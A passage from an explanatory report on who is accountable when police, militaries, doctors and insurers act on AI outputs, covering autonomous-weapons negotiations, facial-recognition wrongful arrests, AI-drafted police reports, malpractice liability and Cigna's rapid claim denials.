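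A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. In August 2026 the ICRC welcomed the latest draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for human judgment and control, and for weapons whose workings people could predict, trace and explain.

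The Red Cross wanted two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that attack people, because the Red Cross doubts that such weapons could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a military target while it carries troops and then go back to carrying commuters, and a machine may not detect the change. The officer's house was likewise a military target only while commanders used it, so under this rule an army could not have left the decision to attack it to an autonomous weapon.

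The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising it. IANS reports that the diplomats removed a requirement for people to review military targets that AI had identified before an attack. They also removed requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, and references to explaining and tracing the weapons' decisions. The report still treats human judgment and control as necessary for complying with international law. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

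The states that accepted the surviving words interpret them differently. In a machine-made United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey's delegate says that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant human control. The group's chair explained that the text covers a weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended, whereas the American directive classifies weapons by how forces intend to use them. A drone that could choose targets itself but normally waits for an operator might therefore count as autonomous under the group's text and semi-autonomous under the American directive.

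The convention's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. According to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries supported a binding agreement and about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were also reluctant and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian. NATO's members were divided, since Belgium belonged to a group of seven states that wanted a treaty within a year.

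According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, most states had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to be completed by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft offered only to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

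The experts now have two years to develop this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian thought Russia had deliberately wasted time while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because the United States could seek agreement on a text and still oppose making it binding.

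Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would avoid the veto and could move faster. But the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join, so the treaty would mainly bind the states that least need restricting. Its supporters would have to hope that it stigmatized these weapons enough to influence states that had not joined.

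### What an approver can be held to

The texts ask surprisingly little of the individual who approves an attack.

| Text | What it asks of the approver | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | In force, under revision |
| April 2026 targeting doctrine | Commanders answer for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for their legality | In force, unpublished |
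| NSPM-11 | No specific duty when approving an attack | In force |
| Senate committee's text | Exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force | Proposed |
| Geneva experts' report | Human judgment and control, which some states read as adding nothing to existing law | Not binding |

The directive's requirement of "appropriate care" comes closest to a personal duty, and it applies to anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Suppose a captain knows that the tanks have scattered and has no idea how the drones tell a tank from a tractor, but releases the swarm anyway. Her superiors could discipline her for lacking appropriate care. She would have a good defence if she had used the drones exactly as the Army trained her to, because the directive requires the Army to certify that operators have been trained properly. The people who certified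 her would then face more scrutiny.

The officer with the list of targets may not have even this duty, because her software is not a weapon. The law of war still requires her to verify targets, and her army can punish her for neglecting to do so. The family's relatives cannot use NSPM-11 against her or her government, because it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. The Senate's text would at least require records that might show an investigator why the software chose the house.

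The requirement that American and Russian diplomats removed in Geneva would have applied most directly to her work, because somebody would have had to review each target that AI identified. But unless the text also explained what a review involves, a 20-second glance might have been enough. A binding rule of meaningful human control could do more by obliging her government to give her the time and information to judge the target. She could cite the rule in her defence if she had only four minutes, but if she had an hour and the drone footage and approved the strike without looking, she could no longer blame a lack of time or information.

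## What must police check before acting on an AI match or alert?

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. That requires more than suspicion but less than proof. A lower standard, reasonable suspicion, allows a brief stop and questioning if the officer can point to specific facts. In England, an officer who arrests without a warrant needs reasonable grounds both to suspect the person and to think the arrest is necessary. The detective with the blurred still therefore has to decide how much a face match counts towards those grounds.

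### From a photograph to an arrest

A search starts with a probe image, usually a still from a security camera. The detective should first check that it shows the right person. In 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after software had correctly recognised him in footage from a bank. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that he had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque there the same day, and that a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time stamp on his transaction would have revealed the mistake.

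The software compares the probe image with a database, often of arrest photographs, and lists the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list is the wrong person's.

An analyst then picks one candidate or none. In 2023 Detroit police were looking for a woman involved in an armed carjacking, and had a low-quality still in which a hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The search produced 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An analyst chose Porcha Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager confirmed his choice. Nothing in the court record explains how he chose her.

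The detective next looks for evidence to support the match, often by showing a witness a photo line-up of the suspect and at least five other people. The carjacking victim picked out Woodruff's picture, an eight-year-old police photograph.

Finally, the detective asks for a warrant. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the warrant for Woodruff, but people who approve warrants depend on what the detective tells them. In The Daily Record (2026), Mitha Nandagopalan of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, says that officers who leave out the face search are "hiding or burying the unreliable step".

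Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her. The detective saw at once that Woodruff was not the woman in the video, but believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. The detective tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. Woodruff still spent the day in custody, and the charges lasted almost three weeks.

### Why a line-up adds so little

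A line-up is a useful test when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as his fingerprints on the till. If he is innocent, he probably doesn't look much like the robber, so a witness is unlikely to pick him. But a face search selects people who look like the robber, so a witness could easily pick an innocent man it found. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that a witness may find it impossible to tell such a person from the culprit.

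Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 72%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to 34%.

The detective's own comparison of the two faces has the same weakness. He needs evidence that does not depend on the man's appearance, such as phone location data or fingerprints.

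Police can make a weak line-up worse by prompting the witness. In St. Louis, detectives ran facial recognition software on a blurred image of a hooded man in a surgical mask, who had helped to beat a security guard on a train platform. The guard had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He leaned towards another man's photograph, but an officer urged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he then chose Christopher Gatlin, the man the software had suggested. His choice was the only evidence when police filed the complaint. A judge later threw it out, and the lead detective admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

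### Who skipped the checks, and who paid

The Post found 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to show what officers did after a match. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, mostly against their own rules, so a written rule is often not enough to prevent such arrests. The 23 departments are not a random sample, so the figure does not show how common the practice is nationally.

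| Person and place | Time in custody | What police reportedly failed to use | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Not given | DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else | The town, $300,000 |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | About 30 hours | A witness who had seen the thief in person | The city, $300,000 |
| Kylese Perryman, Minnesota, 2021 | 5 days | His alibi, and tattoos the suspect lacked | The city, sum not reported |
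| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis, 2021 | 16 or 17 months | Any evidence besides the line-up | Nobody yet; he is suing |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | 1 day | A recent picture of her | Nobody; she lost in court |
| Jason Vernau, Miami, 2024 | 3 days | The time of his bank transaction | No payment reported |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky case, 2025 | 15 days | Proof that he was at work in another state | Nobody yet; he is suing |
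| Angela Lipps, North Dakota case, 2025 | Over 5 months | Her travel and financial records | Nobody yet; she is suing |

Most of the missing checks would have taken little effort. Williams's case went wrong partly because police showed the line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video. The state analyst who chose him from hundreds of candidates later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern". Perryman's lawyers argued that investigators held no line-up, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*.

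Lipps's case comes closest to an experiment because two police forces reportedly had the same match and responded differently. She lived in Tennessee, roughly 1,200 miles from the bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, and said she had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a Fargo detective sought a warrant without corroborating the match. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays Fox News, reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing supported the match. These are allegations in a lawsuit, although Fargo's police and city government acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026.

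Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after a face match. The true number is probably higher, because police seldom disclose face searches. Some people may also plead guilty to crimes they did not commit. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* that a match plus a line-up puts people under heavy pressure to plead guilty.

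### Detroit's required checks

Williams's settlement did more than pay him. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes police rules that cover each step:

- Officers may search only with a still image, and only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions. Analysts must reject an unsuitable image.
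- A second analyst and a supervisor must sign off on the candidate.
- The report on the match must warn that it is not an identification. It must also list faults in the image, any editing, and the number and dates of the candidate's other photographs in the database.
- Before any photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and none may come from the face search.
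- A match and a line-up together do not justify an arrest. Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders.
- The report on the match must accompany any request for a warrant.

Details about the photographs help an investigator test a match. If the database holds five pictures of a man and the software returned only the oldest, the investigator should ask why the newer ones did not match.

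The most important change is the requirement for evidence other than the match. After Williams's arrest, Detroit had already adopted a policy requiring three independent sign-offs, according to its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Three people approved the match with Woodruff. They could all agree, perhaps correctly, that she resembled the woman in the still, but none of them had to find out where she had been on the night of the carjacking.

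Detroit's police also agreed to audit arrests and warrants going back to 2017 and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. Breaking the rules on face searches is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The agreement applies only in Detroit, and a federal court can enforce it until June 2028.

### Why officers rarely pay

Woodruff sued the detective and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found no violation of Woodruff's rights. A valid warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, so Woodruff had to show that the detective had lied or left out something important, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The detective had a record of Woodruff's tattoo and had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy thought leaving this out might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough.

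Woodruff also argued that a short drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy answered that Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. By that reasoning, the detective was legally safer for not having investigated further. Yet she had a promising lead from the day before the line-up, when a man whom police had caught driving the stolen car identified the woman in a picture as "Trinidad" and said he was friends with her on Facebook.

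The ACLU had argued that the face search tainted the line-up, but Woodruff's side declined to adopt that argument, so Levy did not rule on it. She added that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity anyway. This doctrine protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right, which usually means one recognized in an earlier case with similar facts. Its defenders say officers should not have to pay for breaking a rule that no court had announced.

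But the doctrine also delays court rulings on what officers must do. When Michael Oliver sued over another Detroit arrest, the detective claimed immunity and the case ended in a settlement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Settlements compensate people sooner, but they leave no ruling to guide other officers. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Detroit also offered to settle with Woodruff, and that her lawyer said she would appeal.

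Under federal civil rights law, a city is not automatically liable when its employees violate someone's rights. The claimant must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, so a sensible written rule can help protect the city even if its detectives ignore the rule.

A ruling in November 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. After a man tried to cash a fake cheque in Florence, Kentucky, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face search that led him to Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the two men had different head shapes, hair, features and complexions. In his complaint, Kilmer said only that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the video. Under his department's policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

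Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He denied Kilmer immunity at this stage and found good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

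The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Woodruff's detective had a witness and, in Levy's view, had not recklessly misled anyone. Kilmer allegedly had only the match and concealed it. Michigan and Kentucky share a federal appeals court, so lawyers in both states can now cite Meredith's ruling when a detective claims to have had no warning. A detective who relies on a match and a line-up, as Woodruff's did, still has a stronger defence than that evidence justifies.

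### The alert that somebody cancelled

Police usually have time to check the result of a face search, but they may not have time to check an alert about a gun. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty crisp packet. Gun-detection software from the company Omnilert flagged the packet in camera footage as a possible weapon. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him.

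Omnilert said its staff reviewed the image, thought it looked like a gun and passed it to the school district's safety team. That team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said the system had worked as intended by quickly bringing the image to people for verification.

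The safety team had the picture, understood it and quickly reached the right answer. But it could not stop what followed, because the alert could reach the principal before the team had finished, and she could act on it alone. Although there was nominally a human in the loop, the team was in practice only "on the loop", reviewing the alert without its approval being required, and it had no direct way to stop the police.

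The school could have fixed this by withholding the alert from the principal until the safety team confirmed it, though that would lose some seconds if the gun were real. Or it could have told everyone at once and made sure that a cancellation reached the same people just as fast, including the police on their way. Either way, the dispatcher should ask whether anyone has confirmed the weapon, because officers who hear only that a student has a gun will approach him as if he does.

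### Live cameras and the rule of two

British police use live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras probably scanned him in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over who to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The force had also not adequately assessed the privacy risks, or taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

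On the last point, the force relied partly on its practice of having an officer check every match before anyone acted on it. The judges thought this was not enough, because people also misidentify faces. They did not ban the technology, and they accepted that its effect on Bridges himself had been proportionate to its purpose. The European Court of Human Rights went further, on different facts, in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). It found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using face recognition to identify him and, apparently, to find and arrest him on the Moscow metro.

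The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. For systems that identify people at a distance, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The article exempts police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could remove the second check where a mistake is most likely to get someone detained.

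A second reviewer can help if the first was tired or careless. But Woodruff's case shows that the second may add little if both are looking at the same lookalike, especially if the second knows whom the first chose. "Separately" should mean that the second reviewer sees the probe image and several candidates without knowing the first reviewer's choice. Another provision of the Act may protect suspects better. When police search recorded footage, they may not rely on the system's output alone for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, both provisions apply only from December 2027.

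### Scores and reports

AI can also influence what happens after an arrest. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after referring to his high score on COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging his score.

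The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn of its limits, including the secrecy, the use of data about groups, and concerns about racial bias. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may well be true, but nobody can check it without a provisional sentence recorded before he saw the score.

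Police reports raise a similar problem because officers can now have a language model draft them from body camera audio. A report is supposed to give the officer's own account, and prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers rely on it. If the draft contains a wrongly transcribed word or an action that never happened, an officer who only skims it can miss the error and submit it as their own account.

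A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires any police report written with the help of AI to say so. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police force must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report, with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. The signature alone would be little proof that the officer checked the report, but the draft lets a defence lawyer see if he changed nothing and question him about any sentence that the recording contradicts.

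### The police case

The best figures in favour of face recognition come from London, where the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live cameras in the year to September 2025. Many of those arrested were wanted for serious offences. The police scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts. American police also used face recognition to identify people who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Investigators gathered phone locations and social media posts as well, and the tool's defenders say police should use it alongside other evidence in this way.

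Defenders can also point out that people make mistakes without software. The Post cites 986 exonerations in the United States since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, far more than the known wrongful arrests from face matches. Biometric Update, a trade publication, ran the headline *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*. The Florence prosecutor told the Post that officers must be free to use common sense.

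The London figures are impressive, but they come from a favourable setting, where police choose where to put the cameras and an officer can talk to the person before making an arrest. Even there, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The checks on the street can also fail. In 2024, a camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker. He said officers kept demanding his fingerprints after he had shown them identification, and he later took the force to court.

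Nobody has comparable figures for the American searches. The software is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but the Post found no independent test of how it performs with the poor images and long candidate lists that detectives use. The comparison with mistaken witnesses is also uneven, because people are exonerated after a conviction and most of the arrests here never led to a conviction. When police take a face search result straight to a witness, they still depend on someone who may be mistaken.

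In a randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that officers wrote reports no faster with AI software, even though saving time is its main promised benefit. Newer tools may do better, but a force should measure how much time they save before it accepts the risk of using them.

A duty to corroborate matches would also take police some time. Suppose a check takes two hours and five matches in every hundred are wrong. Checking all hundred would take 200 hours, or 40 hours, one detective's working week, for each innocent person kept out of jail. By comparison, Lipps spent about 23 weeks in custody.

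Cases are harder when the image is clear, the match is strong, and no other evidence exists. A strict rule will sometimes leave a guilty person free, and police are right to count that as a harm. But even under such a rule, a detective can use the match to decide whom to talk to and whose alibi to check.

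## Who answers when doctors or insurers follow AI advice?

The radiologist's patient has a better chance of compensation than the man the detective arrested, because the patient doesn't have to show that anyone lied or acted recklessly. Ordinary carelessness is enough for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The patient must prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the required standard, and that her failure injured him.

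Many claims over late diagnosis fail because patients cannot prove injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two because a cure had been unlikely even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance. But if the faint tumour on the old scan was probably already incurable, an English court might award the radiologist's patient very little, however carelessly the radiologist had looked at the scan.

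### A standard that doctors largely set

American courts traditionally required a doctor to use the skill and knowledge that doctors normally have, and each side called experts to tell the jury what that was. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which allows a jury to find a common practice careless.

English law changed in a similar way. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The hospital won. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may, in rare cases, reject the experts' view if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

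If several respected radiologists testify that they also just glance at scans the software has cleared, *Bolam* alone might protect the radiologist. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could ask why they thought a glance was enough. Being busy would be a poor reason, but a trial showing that glancing misses no more tumours than a full reading would be a good one.

The English Court of Appeal considered similar work in *Penney v East Kent* (2000), where screeners had reported three women's cervical smears as negative and the women later developed cancer. The court treated what was on the slides as a question of fact that the judge could settle after hearing the experts. It also accepted that a competent screener would pass a slide as normal only if she was absolutely confident. On that approach, the radiologist would need to show that a competent colleague who had actually read the scan might also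 have missed the tumour.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how American malpractice law applies to a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from AI. They imagined a tool that recommends either the usual dose of a cancer drug or a much higher one. The advice may be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it, which gives eight cases.

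| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, and right | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Usual care, but wrong | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, and right | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual care, but wrong | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

The patient is injured in four of the eight cases. The doctor is probably liable in two of those four. She departed from usual care in both, and whether she followed the AI's advice makes no difference to her liability.

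Liability law can reward the worse choice. Suppose a tool recommends an unusual dose, and such recommendations are right nine times in ten. A doctor who follows the advice has a 10% chance of harming the patient and being liable for it. If she gives the usual dose instead, she has a 90% chance of harming the patient, but the law probably protects her. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" way to use AI is to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. If doctors used it only that way, patients would lose most of the benefit of a tool that is better than usual practice.

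The scheme fits the radiologist less well. Her software did not recommend a treatment, and usual care for a chest scan is to read it. She departed from usual care by signing without reading the scan, even though she agreed with the machine. Using AI just for confirmation protects a doctor only if she has formed her own view first.

Usual care also changes. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected doctors to be able to cite AI advice as a defence well before courts held them liable for rejecting it. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist quoted by MDedge, said that if software became part of the standard of care for finding blood clots in the lung, a doctor who missed one without using it could be at legal risk. He said medicine had not reached that stage. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who ignored the software would be safe for as long as a responsible group of her colleagues did the same and could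 give a sensible reason.

### What mock jurors think

In 2019 there was essentially no case law on liability for medical AI, and there is still no well-known judgment on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting a modern AI system's advice. Many claims settle privately, so injuries may have occurred without leading to a judgment. Without such judgments to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

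In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one version each of the cancer-drug case. The AI recommended either the usual dose or one five times higher, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. About a third failed comprehension questions, but including their answers did not change the results.

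Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
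|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the higher dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Under Price and colleagues' reading of the law, a doctor who rejects an AI's unusual advice and gives the usual dose should be safe from liability, while one who follows the advice should be liable if it goes wrong. But in 2020 the mock jurors rated the second doctor slightly more reasonable, and in the later study the two were statistically equivalent. The advice seems to have given the doctor an excuse for departing from usual care. The law may therefore be less of a deterrent to using AI than Price and colleagues' reading suggests, though a doctor who knows the law only from textbooks may still be afraid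 to use it.

These ratings differ from jury verdicts because the participants heard no rival experts and did not discuss the case with each other. The German doctors were volunteers from four university hospitals. The ratings also don't measure how likely each choice is to harm a patient, which affects the risk of a lawsuit as much as a jury's sympathy does.

Michael Bernstein's team at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to consider two cases, one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and one in which a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned. Half did when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

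Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, only a third of participants who were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. Another possible reason is that if the AI's negative results are seldom wrong but this one was, the bleed was probably hard to see.

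These results give radiologists a reason to accept the software's warnings even when they disagree. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's marks permanently with the images. Every warning a radiologist rejects there could therefore become evidence. Suppose a radiologist correctly dismisses 200 false alarms and wrongly dismisses a warning about one real bleed. The jury will see the scan with the bleed but may never hear about the false alarms unless her lawyer brings them up.

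Radiologists may be better protected in court if they read a scan on their own before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had also read it beforehand without AI. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Earlier experiments suggest that a separate first reading can also reduce automation bias. But a hospital could tell radiologists to record a hasty first opinion just because it would look better to a jury.

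### Hospitals and makers

Under current law, doctors and hospitals bear most of the liability, according to Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the scheme, in Medical Economics (2025). The 18 American and European surgeons her team interviewed in focus groups generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs, even when they used AI. Radiologists are less sure. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI contributed to harm, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

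Hospitals, as employers, usually pay for their doctors' negligence. In England a state indemnity scheme normally covers the claim, so the radiologist would not personally pay the patient. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right if it buys software without testing it on its own patients, fails to train staff, or never audits the results. In the United States, a hospital must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools.

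The patient could also sue the software's maker, but makers have several defences. An American manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by telling the doctor about a danger, since the law expects the doctor to protect the patient. It may also argue that software is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes that argument for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 by expressly covering software.

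Courts have let some claims against makers proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a suit against the maker of hospital ordering software, which had allegedly scheduled a surgical patient's oxygen monitoring differently than the surgeon intended. The software was not AI, but the surgeon's part in the order did not automatically free the company from liability.

Hospitals and AI vendors can agree by contract who will pay if a patient is hurt. A vendor may require the hospital to promise that a doctor will check every result, and to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues. If the hospital then gives its radiologist more scans than she can check, it has broken that promise. The patient can still sue the vendor because he never signed the contract, but the contract can make the hospital cover what the vendor owes him.

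### Can the doctor check the reasoning?

American device law depends partly on whether clinicians can check the software's advice, as these contracts assume they can. Under a 2016 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate certain decision-support software as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let her "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

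The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Developers should explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations, and how they tested it. The software should also show the clinician which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. The FDA does not think software meets the conditions if it supports decisions too urgent for the clinician to review this information. The FDA had also expected software to offer several options, but it now does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because the software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate.

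The radiologist's software analyses images, so the FDA would regulate it no matter how well its results were explained. A tool that suggests antibiotics from a patient's records might escape regulation if a clinician can check the reasons for its suggestions, even if nobody in her clinic ever does. She would then have less protection from the regulator, because the FDA had not examined the tool, and less protection in court, because she could have checked the reasons.

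How well FDA review protects the maker of an AI device from lawsuits depends on the type of review. Most AI devices enter the market because they are similar enough to an existing device, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that patients may sue the makers of such devices under state law. Makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review have much stronger protection.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

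In health care, the best-documented examples of people who approve decisions in name only work for insurers. An American health insurer can refuse to pay for care that is not "medically necessary", but its own doctors often have to approve the refusal. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether its policy covered a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. PxDx only matched treatment codes to diagnosis codes, so it was not AI in the modern sense. If the codes didn't match, it sent the claim to a Cigna doctor for sign-off.

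In 2023 ProPublica reported, from company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each (figures relayed in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). That is about 100 hours of doctors' time for 300,000 denials. Nobody could have opened a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, although patients had been told that a doctor would decide.

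In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a California lawsuit, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, that PxDx also sped up approvals, and that patients could appeal. The court has dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because they could identify no plan terms that required Cigna to pay or prohibited a system like PxDx.

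Cigna's best point is that some denials need no medical judgment. If a policy covers a test for only three diagnoses and the claim lists a fourth, spending an hour on the file may not change the decision. But a covered diagnosis can also be missing from the claim because of a clerical mistake, which a doctor would discover only by looking at the file. And if no judgment is needed, the doctor's approval seems to add only the appearance that a doctor decided.

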